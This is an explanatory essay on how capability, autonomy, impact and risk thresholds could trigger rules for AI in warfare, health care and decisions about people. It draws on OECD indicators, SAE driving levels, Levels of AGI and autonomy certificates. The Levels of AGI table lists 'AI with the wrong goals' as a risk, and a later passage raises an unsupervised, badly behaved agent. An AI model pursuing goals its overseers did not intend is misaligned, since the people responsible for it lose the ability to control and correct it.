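# Capability thresholds for AI in warfare, health care and decisions about people

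## What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a level of performance at which a rule begins to require something new, such as a review, a safeguard or a halt. The idea matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because systems keep improving and somebody has to decide when the rules on their use start to apply. In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with mostly wealthy members, published scales that compare AI with human abilities. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, such scales can show which levels of performance may raise ethical or safety concerns. The concerns it lists are decisions without accountability, autonomy in warfare and autonomy in health care. That passage doesn't attach a level to any of them, so it leaves open at what level of performance the deployment of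 a system needs a public rule.

The OECD presents the list as a set of performance levels, but autonomy and accountability depend on what people let the system do and who answers for the result, not on how well the system performs. A rule that measured only performance could miss all three concerns.

### The four parts

A complete threshold is an if-then rule with four parts: a measure, a level on that measure, a domain where the rule applies, and a consequence. A health ministry might, for example, set a rule for programs that detect melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of moles. Once a program finds 95% of the melanomas in a standard test, any clinic must put it through a clinical trial before using it to screen adults. The measure is the share of melanomas found, the level is 95%, the domain is adult screening, and the consequence is the trial.

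The European Union's AI Act contains a rule of the same form, which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use as an example in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. If a developer trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. This is a trigger (a condition that brings a rule into force) but not a capability threshold, because it measures computing power. For weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose rules with an explicit "then-part". The conditions include where a weapon will operate and how it will perform its tasks, and the then-part sets the kind of human control the law would require each time anyone uses it.

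A capability threshold works as a rule only if it has a measure, a consequence and a domain. Scales with no consequence attached, such as the OECD's, only describe capability. If a rule has a consequence but no measure, such as "advanced systems need oversight", every vendor can argue that its own system is not advanced. Without a domain, the same level has to apply to sorting photographs and choosing military targets.

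Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They counted the matching safeguards as part of a capability threshold, but noted that other people use the term for the level of capability alone. In the four-part form, safeguards are part of the consequence. The survey used a separate term, "red line", for a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

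### Five quantities that people run together

Capability is what a system can do, usually measured on a test or against people. The melanoma program that finds 95 cancers in 100 has that capability whether or not a clinic uses it.

Reliability is whether a system does the same thing every time, including under ordinary disturbances. If a nurse photographs one mole twice, under two lamps, a reliable program gives the same answer both times. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by acting on websites, files or databases. The researchers ran each task five times and, as one of twelve metrics, computed (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five, because the metric measures only consistency.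 An agent that succeeds in four of the five scores 0.36. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, accuracy rose far more than overall reliability did, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper acknowledges that two sets of test tasks are a narrow base, but the result is a good reason to distrust any threshold that rests on a single high score. The OECD counts a level on its scales as reached only where AI performs robustly and reliably.

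Autonomy is how much people let a system do without their involvement or approval. A melanoma program has more autonomy when it reports to the patient than when it reports to a dermatologist. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a less capable one can run unattended on simple, well-defined work. More autonomy means less oversight, because a system gains autonomy only as outside direction becomes rarer or weaker (*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, 2025).

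Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turned the distinction into a procedure for the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work. They compare an AI agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still has to ask first. Reviewers first assess what the system can do, which sets the maximum autonomy it may have. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they lower the permitted level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even under full human control, the company does not deploy the system. Most tests of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), so people using them can mistake what a system could do for what its operators allow.

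Impact is how much a decision can affect people, and an impact level grades a decision system on this basis. Telling a patient that a melanoma is harmless may lead to their death, while recommending the wrong film only wastes an evening. Impact also depends a good deal on whether a decision can be reversed. Zheng and colleagues contrast a change to stored computer code, which a programmer can undo, with commands to an industrial chemical process, which nobody can undo.

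Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. For the melanoma program, it might be the number of cancers missed in a year and what happens to those patients. Risk depends on the other four quantities and on how often people use the system.

The same capability can carry very different risks, depending on how widely a program is used and whether anyone checks its results. A program that errs in 1% of cases gives 1 wrong result in 100 cases and 10,000 in a million. If a doctor reviews every result and catches nine errors in ten, 1,000 of those 10,000 remain. An average error rate can also hide who bears the errors. If they all fall on a group that makes up 5% of patients, one in five members of that group gets a wrong result. Averages also hide how severe errors are, which is why Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score. If safety were averaged in, an agent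 that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still score well.

### Who checks, and who answers

Under human approval, usually called "human in the loop", a person must agree before each action takes effect. Under human supervision, or "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Amoroso and Tamburrini place the two at adjacent levels on a scale of human control over weapons, which they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At one level, a program selects targets and a human must approve the attack. At the next, the program selects targets and attacks them, but a human can override it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes a weapon beyond both levels, the "human-out-of-the-loop" weapon, as able to select targets and deliver force with no human input.

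Approval and supervision differ most when an inattentive operator does nothing, because an attack that requires approval waits, while a supervised attack goes ahead.

Accountability is different from human approval. It exists when an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, answer for it and correct it if it is wrong. A clerk in a benefits office might click "agree" on every refusal that a program proposes, without knowing the reasons or being able to reopen a case. A human has then approved each refusal, but the process lacks accountability. An agency could also let the program decide alone, give reasons for each refusal and correct mistakes on appeal, which would make it accountable even though no human approved the decisions. A decision about a person in which no human plays a meaningful part is called a solely automated decision. Adding a human to the process therefore does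 not by itself meet the OECD's concern about decisions without accountability.

Zheng and colleagues link the two with a limit that no agent should have more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to answer for. They also describe how failures change as autonomy grows. While people supervise the work, a failure is an unwanted action that someone can often reverse. Once people only set the goals, most failures come from design errors, and the person who ought to answer for a failure may have written a specification months earlier.

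### Why risk should help to set the level

Koessler and colleagues distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a system needs extra safety measures. A risk threshold, the more natural limit if harm is what matters, is the likelihood and severity of harm beyond which a risk is unacceptable. They write about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, but borrow from industries that routinely use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

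Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds. A capability is only a proxy for harm, which also depends on how many people would misuse a system, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. If a company sets limits in a common unit, such as deaths, it can hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard. With capability thresholds, it may accept quite different amounts of risk from each without anyone noticing. Fixing a limit beforehand also makes it harder for the company to conclude afterwards that whatever it found was acceptable.

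Nobody can yet estimate these risks well. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. Companies know their own systems, but governments have the intelligence on likely attackers. A company that wants to stay under a limit also has a motive to estimate low. Tests of capability are much less uncertain, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. The first step is to decide how much risk is acceptable. The second is to build a risk model, which maps the paths from a capability to a harm. The third is to find the capability at which the risk would pass the limit without added safeguards. Companies would then base their decisions mainly on the capability threshold. As long as risk estimates remain poor, the risk threshold should inform the choice of capability threshold without determining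 it.

The same risk threshold can lead to different capability thresholds, depending on how many people the program screens and whether anyone checks its results. Suppose the ministry's risk threshold for the melanoma program is ten missed melanomas a year, and 100,000 people come for screening, 200 of whom have the disease. If nobody checks its results, the program must find 190 of the 200, or 95%. If a dermatologist catches half of the melanomas it misses, the program can miss 20, so it needs to find only 180, or 90%. If twice as many people come, with the same rate of disease and nobody checking, it must find 390 of 400, or 97.5%.

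The method starts from a number, which is hard to choose. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion per year. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes the lack of agreed criteria for intolerable risk as a persistent problem. AI developers do not always base their capability thresholds on such a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed OpenAI's framework and found no explicit link between its thresholds and its definition of severe harm.

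Experts only mildly support basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds. Respondents to a survey by Schuett and colleagues rated the proposal 0.54 on average, on a scale from −2 to 2. Private-sector respondents averaged −0.08 and the others 0.70. Basing capability thresholds on threat models, also called risk models, scored higher, at 1.05. Schuett co-wrote both the survey and the recommendation to use risk thresholds, so the low score is unlikely to come from questions biased against it.

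Another objection is that performance tests miss some harms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that capability thresholds are still the usual test of acceptable risk in frontier AI, but they suit risks to fundamental rights poorly. A program might judge benefit claims more accurately than any clerk and still leave a rejected claimant with no reasons and nobody to appeal to. Changing the required accuracy would not help that claimant. A rule would have to be based on impact or autonomy instead, or require accountability directly.

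### Two opposite worries

People may ask for a threshold because they fear that a system is not good enough to trust, or because they fear that it is good enough for people to hand over the decision. The first fear calls for a rule that bans use of the system until it reaches a certain level, and the second calls for a rule that adds a restriction once the system reaches a certain level.

The minimum should depend on how autonomously the system acts. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work before it takes effect. The same agent is unacceptable if it acts without that review.

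People can hand decisions over to a machine while they are still formally in charge. *Defining AI Agents* warns of over-reliance even at a low autonomy level, and Zheng and colleagues note that a system which only gives advice can still make human decisions worse. The tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it is called automation bias, and better performance may well increase it. A dermatologist who finds a mistake in every tenth result has good reason to look closely at each photograph, but one who finds a mistake in every thousandth may go for weeks without seeing any and could easily stop looking. Human approval protects patients from a mediocre program as long as the doctor examines the pictures. It does much less to address the fear of handing over, which is that the doctor no longer examines them.

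## The OECD's five-level scales

The scales behind the OECD's list of concerns are its nine AI Capability Indicators, which it released as a beta version on 3 June 2025. Six cover mental and social abilities: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition (judging one's own reasoning) and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. The other three are vision, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence (acting independently in physical surroundings). The indicators are an obvious place to look for a general capability threshold because an intergovernmental body wrote them for policy makers and they aren't tied to any one company's products.

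### How the OECD built them

The OECD says more than 50 experts worked on the indicators over five years. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The group compared AI with human abilities rather than with work tasks, because a modern economy has tens of thousands of tasks and most of them mix several abilities. Human abilities also change slowly, so the scales should stay usable as AI improves.

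Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI solved long ago (level 1) to everything that people can do with the ability (level 5). Each level differs in kind from the one below it. On the vision scale, a level 1 system does one task almost perfectly under fixed conditions, such as reading barcodes. A level 2 system is still specialized but can handle changes in lighting and camera position. A level 3 system can handle several types of image and more than one task, and a level 4 system comes close to human performance on many tasks and improves with feedback. A level 5 system sees as well as a person in any conditions a person might meet.

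The levels therefore measure breadth and flexibility more than accuracy. The OECD notes that AI at the lowest levels is often faster and more accurate than people. The melanoma program, which only reads photographs of moles, would fit the description of vision level 2 even if it found more cancers than any dermatologist, so a rule that applied from level 4 upwards would not cover it.

Ideally, every level would be based on formal tests taken by both people and AI systems, but many abilities have no such tests, so the experts also used competitions, studies of individual systems and their own judgement. The evidence is very uneven, with thousands of tests for language but no comprehensive one for creativity. For manipulation, the OECD found 11 benchmark tasks (standard tests) that reach the lower levels, but none that fully covers levels 4 or 5. For vision, the experts sampled 120 applications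 from a database of more than 600. Half performed at level 2, three applications performed at level 4 and none performed at level 5. A legislator who set a threshold near the top of a scale would often have no test to enforce it.

The OECD rates AI only on what it does consistently and reliably, but it is inconsistent about how much of a level's description AI must meet. Its overview of the ratings requires "most aspects" of the ability described, while its chapter on method says that AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects" up to that level. The difference affects at least one rating. The experts placed large language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on the border between levels 2 and 3 for language. The models reasoned poorly, invented facts and could not learn while in use, but they received a 3 because they met most of the description of that level.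 Under the stricter wording they would have received a 2. This inconsistency is tolerable in a beta publication, but if a law used the scales, a company's duties could depend on which wording applied.

The OECD acknowledges that the human baseline also varies, with some scales comparing AI with average people and others with experts. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes defining levels by the share of the world's population that would succeed at a task. Nearly everyone can do a level 0 task, and about one person in B⁵ can do a level 5 task, where B is a number that the researchers derive from human test results. If B were 10, that would be one person in 100,000. The researchers calibrated 18 dimensions of ability and knowledge this way. Levels on such scales would have a definite meaning, which the OECD's lack. However, the human results came from limited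 samples, and the researchers used a language model to extrapolate from them to the whole world, so the precision of the levels depends partly on how accurate those extrapolations are.

### The ratings

The published ratings describe the most advanced AI systems of November 2024.

| Scale | Rating | What kept AI below the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Weak analytical reasoning, invented facts, no learning during use |
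| Social interaction | 2 | Chatbots had no body and read social cues poorly; social robots could solve only simple problems |
| Problem solving | 2 | Language models understood everyday descriptions but were too brittle |
| Creativity | 3 | Little ability to assess their own work or adapt to changing settings |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Difficulty with unfamiliar information and with judging their own knowledge |
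| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | No gradual learning from interaction with the world |
| Vision | 3 | No improvement from their own feedback; trouble with large changes in lighting or objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Trouble in moderately cluttered or changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Unreliable at tasks with several steps and at working with people |

Every rating is a 2 or a 3, which the OECD says is an indirect result of how it built the scales. The experts put the steps AI had already taken at the lower levels and the remaining steps at the upper levels, so the state of the art was bound to fall near the middle. The line between levels 3 and 4 marks roughly where research stood in 2024 and was not chosen to mark an increase in danger.

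Each rating also applies to a whole field of research rather than to any one system. The creativity rating of 3 is based on systems such as AlphaZero, a Google program that taught itself chess and found surprising strategies, while language models were typically at level 2. The problem-solving rating of 2 is based on planning programs that follow explicit logical rules and outperform people at jobs such as logistics. Language models could take in a problem described in everyday words, a level 3 skill, but the OECD judged that the kinds of problem they could handle were closer to level 1. A hospital would therefore learn almost nothing from the published 2 about whether it could trust a particular chatbot.

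### Levels without triggers

The OECD writes that some levels "may trigger ethical or safety concerns", but none of the 45 level descriptions contains a trigger for any of its three concerns. The closest thing to a trigger is advice in the commentary on two of the scales, which isn't tied to a particular level. The experts on creativity recommend human oversight of creative AI systems. The experts on robotic intelligence want standards that ensure transparency, fairness and safety, and single out health care and autonomous driving as critical uses.

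Level 5 on all nine scales is the one combination of levels with a connection to risk. The OECD suggests it as a possible benchmark for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the full range of human mental and social abilities, and presents it as more measurable than Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI. Governments could weigh fears about AGI against evidence that AI still falls short of this benchmark. But the OECD sets no duties that apply once a system reaches it, and a system could raise any of the three concerns long before then.

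A companion technical report gives the method in more detail. The OECD says it covers the development of the nine scales, a draft consciousness scale that the OECD left out of the beta, and a way of analysing the demand for skills. Bortolaso's (2025) summary for a European Union website on digital skills, *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, also mentions an "AI Catch-Up Index" that links the scales to data on occupations. Neither account mentions a trigger level.

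The OECD gives a good reason not to use the indicators as legal triggers in its chapter on policy uses, where it calls them "too broad for evaluating specific AI applications". A rule on deployment has to apply to specific applications, such as one diagnostic program in one kind of clinic. The OECD's statement is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim about triggers, unless the levels are meant to start a public debate and not to bring a rule into force. That seems to be the intention. The OECD wants the indicators to prompt "values-based discussions" about deployment, and it leaves it to talks with people in the occupation concerned to settle whether society ever wants AI to do a given task.

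### Matching the levels to the three concerns

The OECD has not matched its levels to warfare, health care or unaccountable decisions, so the matching below is an interpretation of its level descriptions.

Each of the five levels has a health care example on at least one scale. On the problem-solving scale, a level 1 system can diagnose straightforward conditions from structured data, such as test results or answers to set questions. A level 2 system can solve medical problems that someone has put in technical terms, and a level 3 system can solve problems put in everyday words. A level 4 system can solve some of the problems that medical professionals face, and must also notice for itself that there is a problem. On the robotic scale, machines that transport medical supplies are at level 2, hospital robots that transport and clean are at level 3, and home-assistance robots for people with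 disabilities are at level 5.

A system's level doesn't determine how much autonomy it has. A clinic could let a level 1 program send diagnoses straight to patients, and a hospital could limit a level 4 system to advising its doctors.

An OECD example shows how much influence a mid-level system could have. In it, AI has reached level 3, the midpoint of the problem-solving scale, when an epidemic begins. It is strong in science and medicine but more limited in social and ethical reasoning. The AI detects the disease, recommends that the authorities declare a pandemic, designs and runs laboratory experiments, proposes a treatment and helps governments distribute medical stocks. People direct the overall effort and supply the ethical reasoning. The example ends well, so the OECD does not have to settle who would be accountable for a mistaken recommendation or an unfair distribution of medicine,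 but these questions arise at level 3.

The knowledge scale is the most relevant to decisions about people. At level 5, AI could make public policy decisions and argue legal cases. Level 1 covers exact record keeping, in which a program stores facts in tables and applies fixed rules to them. Devising a benefits policy is at level 5, but a level 1 program can apply the policy to a particular family by comparing their declared income with tax records and refusing the benefit above a set limit. A government can make decisions without accountability, and do serious harm, with software this simple.

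No level description mentions weapons or military use. An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets by itself once someone has activated it, so it has to detect targets and often has to move. Facial recognition and navigating driverless vehicles are typical tasks at vision level 3, and flying near airports without a pilot is at level 4 for robotic intelligence. But a weapon can be autonomous without any of these abilities, such as a gun that fires at whatever moves inside a fenced zone. Its sensors might need only vision level 1, which covers a single task under fixed conditions.

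Deciding whom not to attack is harder. To tell a fighter from someone who is trying to surrender, a machine would probably have to infer intentions from behaviour, an ability that appears at level 3 of the social interaction scale. The OECD rated AI at level 2. On these scales, detecting a person therefore takes less capability than judging whether an attack on that person would be lawful, and an army could field a weapon that can only detect people.

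### Ethical competence comes last

The same difficulty is clearest in the robotic scale, which lists ethical issues as one of six things that make a robot's task harder. In the OECD's short description of level 2, robots "deal with little to no ethical issues". At level 5, they can make ethical decisions and refuse tasks that conflict with legal or moral guidelines.

The phrase about level 2 describes the work that robots at that level do reliably, like picking fruit or moving materials around a factory, and doesn't limit how an owner may use them. A robot that carries medicines along a hospital corridor could also carry explosives there. The ability to refuse appears only at level 5.

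A law that restricted robots only from level 4 or 5 upward would exempt the robots that can't tell a lawful order from an unlawful one. Setting a minimum level would make more sense, for example by banning unsupervised robots below level 5 wherever they could injure someone. But level 5 also requires reasoning, social skill and adaptability that a safe machine may not need, so a strict minimum could outlaw useful robots that never face a moral choice. Legislators would have to specify the settings in which moral choices arise, and that specification would then affect which robots the law covers more than the level would.

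Robots at level 5 have "highly creative goal-setting capabilities" and can refine vague instructions for themselves. Reaching that level would reassure people who fear that machines are not good enough, but it would give those who fear handing decisions over to machines more reason to object.

A strong objection is that a robot's conscience is the wrong safeguard, because commanders, doctors and officials should be responsible for what their machines do. This counts against relying on the scales for this purpose, because a government can hold users to account whether their machine is at level 1 or level 5.

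The level numbers are not consistent across scales. The problem-solving scale places ethical decisions at level 3, provided that someone has described the problem directly. A chatbot that answers written dilemmas might meet that description, but a robot in a crowded street must first detect that it faces a dilemma. The OECD acknowledges a similar inconsistency about invented facts. The knowledge scale places solving this problem at level 5, and the language scale places critical thinking, which should help, at the same level. However, the metacognition scale places critical evaluation of a system's own knowledge at level 3. A rule for "level 3 systems" would therefore be close to meaningless unless it named a scale.

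Autonomy does not rise steadily with the levels. Level 2 robots work with minimal human interaction because their surroundings are simple, while level 4 robots on the manipulation scale may still need a person's confirmation when objects or conditions change.

### Exposure and responsibility

In May 2026 the OECD applied the indicators to jobs. Its AI Exposure Measure compares the level of ability an occupation requires with the level AI has reached on each of the nine scales, and combines the differences into an AI Capability Gap index. A low value means that AI is close to having the abilities the job requires.

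In an earlier example, the OECD tentatively judged that a teacher needs roughly level 5 in language, level 4 in problem solving and level 5 in social interaction to adapt lessons to the needs of different students. The 2024 ratings for AI on those scales were 3, 2 and 2, so AI fell two levels short in language and problem solving and three levels short in social interaction.

The OECD finds that AI is closest to occupations built on routine information processing and administrative work, and furthest from those that require contextual judgement, understanding of other people, complex decisions and responsibility. The measure covers about 900 occupations, according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but LPL’s chief economist sees potential* (2026). Office and administrative support has the smallest gap of any major group, at 0.8, compared with 5.8 for legal occupations and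 6.4 for community and social service. Judges, psychiatrists, anaesthetists and chief executives are among the occupations furthest from current AI.

Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* points out that the measure describes potential exposure and doesn't predict automation or job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and social choices. The OECD does not claim that the jobs with the most responsibility are safe from automation for now. The result also follows partly from how the OECD built its scales. The experts put open-ended judgement and social understanding near the top, so any occupation that depends on them will show a large gap.

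The low end of the index deserves more attention from anyone worried about accountability. Clerks who process files and enter data have a gap close to zero, and in a public agency their work can determine whether somebody gets paid. An agency could automate thousands of decisions about people this way without ever replacing a judge or a senior official. The index measures what an occupation demands of the worker, which can be little even when the claimant has a lot to lose.

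### How far AI has overtaken the ratings

The 2024 ratings were based on language models from the same generation as GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The experts also considered an early preview of o1, a model designed to reason step by step before answering, and still found it too brittle for level 3 in problem solving. The OECD left AI agents released in 2025 to its next edition and planned a first update for early 2026. In mid-2026 the project's web page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, presented the exposure measure but no new ratings, and by October 2026 the published ratings were almost two years old.

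The ratings are certainly out of date as a description of the best systems, but it is hard to say by how many levels. Those for problem solving and metacognition are probably the least likely to still hold, since they depended heavily on faults in 2024 language models. A model can also improve a great deal without moving up a level. Level 4 on the knowledge scale requires AI to learn gradually from its dealings with the world, so a model can't reach it just by answering more questions correctly. The OECD's levels also require reliability, which Rabanser and colleagues found to lag behind accuracy. Newer language models are also weak evidence about robots, whose ratings depended on performance in physical surroundings.

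An error of one level could still considerably change which jobs appear highly exposed to AI. InvestmentNews reports that if AI's cognitive abilities advanced by one level, high exposure would spread from clerical work to computing, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. A law tied to the published ratings would not reflect such a change until the OECD revised them. To keep the ratings current, the OECD planned to survey an expert panel monthly from 2026. It scheduled the first work on new tests for 2027, to cover levels that existing tests don't measure well. Until then, a threshold at those levels would depend largely on expert opinion.

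## The Levels of AGI and scales of autonomy

The OECD's levels describe what AI can do but not how much people let it do. Engineers had scales for that long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely controlled undersea work. The best-known scale now is for driving, from the engineering body SAE International, and several AI scales borrow its form.

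### Who watches the road

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which updates a standard from 2014, defines six levels, numbered 0 to 5. According to Choi, in *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation*, the driver remains in charge at the first three. A level 0 car may warn its driver or brake in an emergency, and cars at levels 1 and 2 help with steering and speed. From level 3 upwards, the system performs the complete driving task, including watching the road. A person in a level 3 car must still be ready to take over when the car signals. A level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody responds, but it drives itself only in certain places or conditions, whereas a level 5 car has no such limits.

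In 2021 Mercedes-Benz received German approval for a level 3 system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The driver can do other things until the car sounds an alert, including reading messages, which would be neglecting the job in a level 2 car. When the alert sounds, the driver may have to start driving again at short notice without having watched the road.

According to *Liability Perspective for Users of Autonomous Vehicles in the EU*, German law requires that driver to take control when the car signals for it, and also when it should be obvious that conditions no longer suit the system. If the car causes damage, the law presumes that the driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. At level 4, a "technical supervisor" takes the driver's place, and the injured person has to prove that the supervisor was at fault.

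Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) explains that the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how a car drives in self-driving mode. The manufacturer or software developer is responsible for those offences instead. The Act is not yet fully in force. Under a separate 2018 Act, an insurer promptly compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the harm.

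When a driver hands control to the car, the law in one country therefore applies a presumption against the driver, while the law in the other protects the driver. A court can use the level to determine who was supposed to be watching the road, but legislators still have to decide who pays.

SAE's levels describe autonomy, not capability. A shuttle that drives slowly around a university campus with nobody on board can be at level 4, while a level 2 car can handle far more roads. Zheng and colleagues object that scales modelled on SAE's often merge what a system can do with what its owner permits. This matters less for cars because the manufacturer designs the driver's role as part of the vehicle, whereas thousands of organisations can use the same AI model, each with different permissions.

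### Percentiles, and what they "unlock"

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, took the driving levels as a precedent for AI in general. Their Levels of AGI, which come from Google DeepMind, rank performance against people:

- Level 1, Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Level 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
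- Level 4, Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, Superhuman: better than everyone.

Level 0 means no AI. "Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so the comparison group for English writing is people fluent and literate in English.

Each level has a narrow version, for a clearly defined task, and a general version, for a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a Superhuman narrow system. A general system earns a level only by reaching it on most tasks, so ChatGPT in September 2023 was Emerging AGI even though it wrote short essays at the Competent level.

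For a single task, a percentile is easier to test than the OECD's descriptions, but it only shows how a system ranks against people. If the typical nurse overlooks one urgent patient in ten, a program can reach the 50th percentile and overlook just as many. The rank also depends on what help the people in the comparison had. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. They propose no test for general systems and decline to set the share of tasks a system must pass. A regulator could use the narrow levels once it had chosen a task and a comparison group, but the general levels aren't ready to be a legal threshold.

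Autonomy has its own scale, also numbered 0 to 5. At level 0, people do everything without AI. The other five levels appear below, each with the capability at which Morris and colleagues think people are likely to use AI successfully in that role.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Capability that makes it likely | Some of the new risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor parts | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skill |
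| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | People and AI set goals and work as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Emotional attachment to AI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and people guide it or do subtasks | Expert AGI | Mass job losses |
| 5: Agent | AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | AI with the wrong goals, concentrated power |

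Morris and colleagues write that capability "unlocks" these levels, but their table contains only predictions about what will work and what people will adopt. Nothing in it stops an organisation from giving a weak system a role that the table assigns to a strong one, and it attaches no duties to the risks. They also expect Expert AGI to make fewer mistakes than its predecessors but put more people out of work, so better performance can reduce one risk while increasing another.

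Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as a deployment choice. Greater capability only widens the range of possible roles for a system. Designers and users choose among those roles, and the risk depends heavily on the task, the interface and the person using the system. Even when fully self-driving cars are common, people may need a car with no automation to learn to drive or to drive in weather that blinds the sensors. They also define AGI by what a system could do, whether or not anyone deploys it, because otherwise a legal or ethical obstacle to deployment would make the system count as less capable. Since the capability scale excludes deployment, autonomy needs its own scale.

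Morris and colleagues assume that an agent at level 5, the top of that scale, behaves as people intend without constant oversight and knows when to consult them. This is a weakness, because the description excludes the agent a regulator would worry about most, a badly behaved one that someone has left to run alone.

### The user's role

Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by defining their levels in terms of what the user does. They illustrate all five levels with the same agent and the same request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

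At L1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and calls on the agent for search terms or summaries. At L2 the user is a collaborator, who divides the work with the agent and can edit the agent's part or take it over. At L3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work but asks the user for expertise and preferences, and the user can request changes but may not be able to take control. At L4 the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. At L5 the user is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off switch.

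The labels are easy to confuse because the "consultant" is the AI at Morris and colleagues' level 2 but the user at Feng and colleagues' L3. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI agent, so an L1 agent that waits for every instruction may be getting its instructions from a program. A low level on this scale therefore guarantees human involvement only if a rule requires the user to be human.

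"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes autonomy certificates as its main governance measure. A certificate is a digital document that states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a body of evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. An outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, would run private tests and issue the certificate if the agent passed. The developer would have to renew the certificate if a new tool or environment invalidated it.

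Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The tester picks a pass mark and first runs the agent with no help. If it passes, it is L5. If it fails, the tester adds approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes, and the amount of help determines the level. This procedure seems to measure both design and ability, since an agent fails the first round if its designers made it wait for approval or if it is bad at the task. A lower pass mark would make the same agent look more autonomous. This is a serious flaw in a certificate that is supposed to record a design decision, and testers would need to check separately whether the agent stops when it should.

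A certificate would supply the measure and the level for a threshold, but a regulator would still have to specify where the threshold applies and what happens when a system reaches it. Zheng and colleagues make the related criticism that the five roles lack a procedure for weighing the consequences of each.

### One triage program at three levels

Suppose a hospital buys a program that sorts emergency patients into "urgent" and "can wait" better than 90% of triage nurses do, which makes it an Expert narrow system. On a typical day 200 patients arrive, 20 of whom are urgent. The program marks 30 patients as urgent, including 19 of the 20 urgent cases. One of the 170 patients it marks as able to wait is in danger. A nurse needs six minutes to assess a patient properly.

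At L1, the nurse is the operator, who assesses all 200 patients and asks the program for a second opinion when one would help. This takes 20 hours of nursing time a day, the same as before the hospital bought the program. Nurses must be able to do triage themselves and must form a view before looking at the program's answer. The patient in danger comes to harm only if the nurse also misses the signs or defers to the program.

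With the nurse as approver (L4), the program sends urgent patients straight through, and the nurse signs off on every "can wait" decision. Properly assessing those 170 people would take 17 hours and would save very little time. Reading the program's summary for 30 seconds per patient would take only 85 minutes, but the summary will omit any symptom that the program failed to record. The arrangement saves time mostly by making the check less thorough, and the nurse has to stay alert for one error among 170 mostly correct answers.

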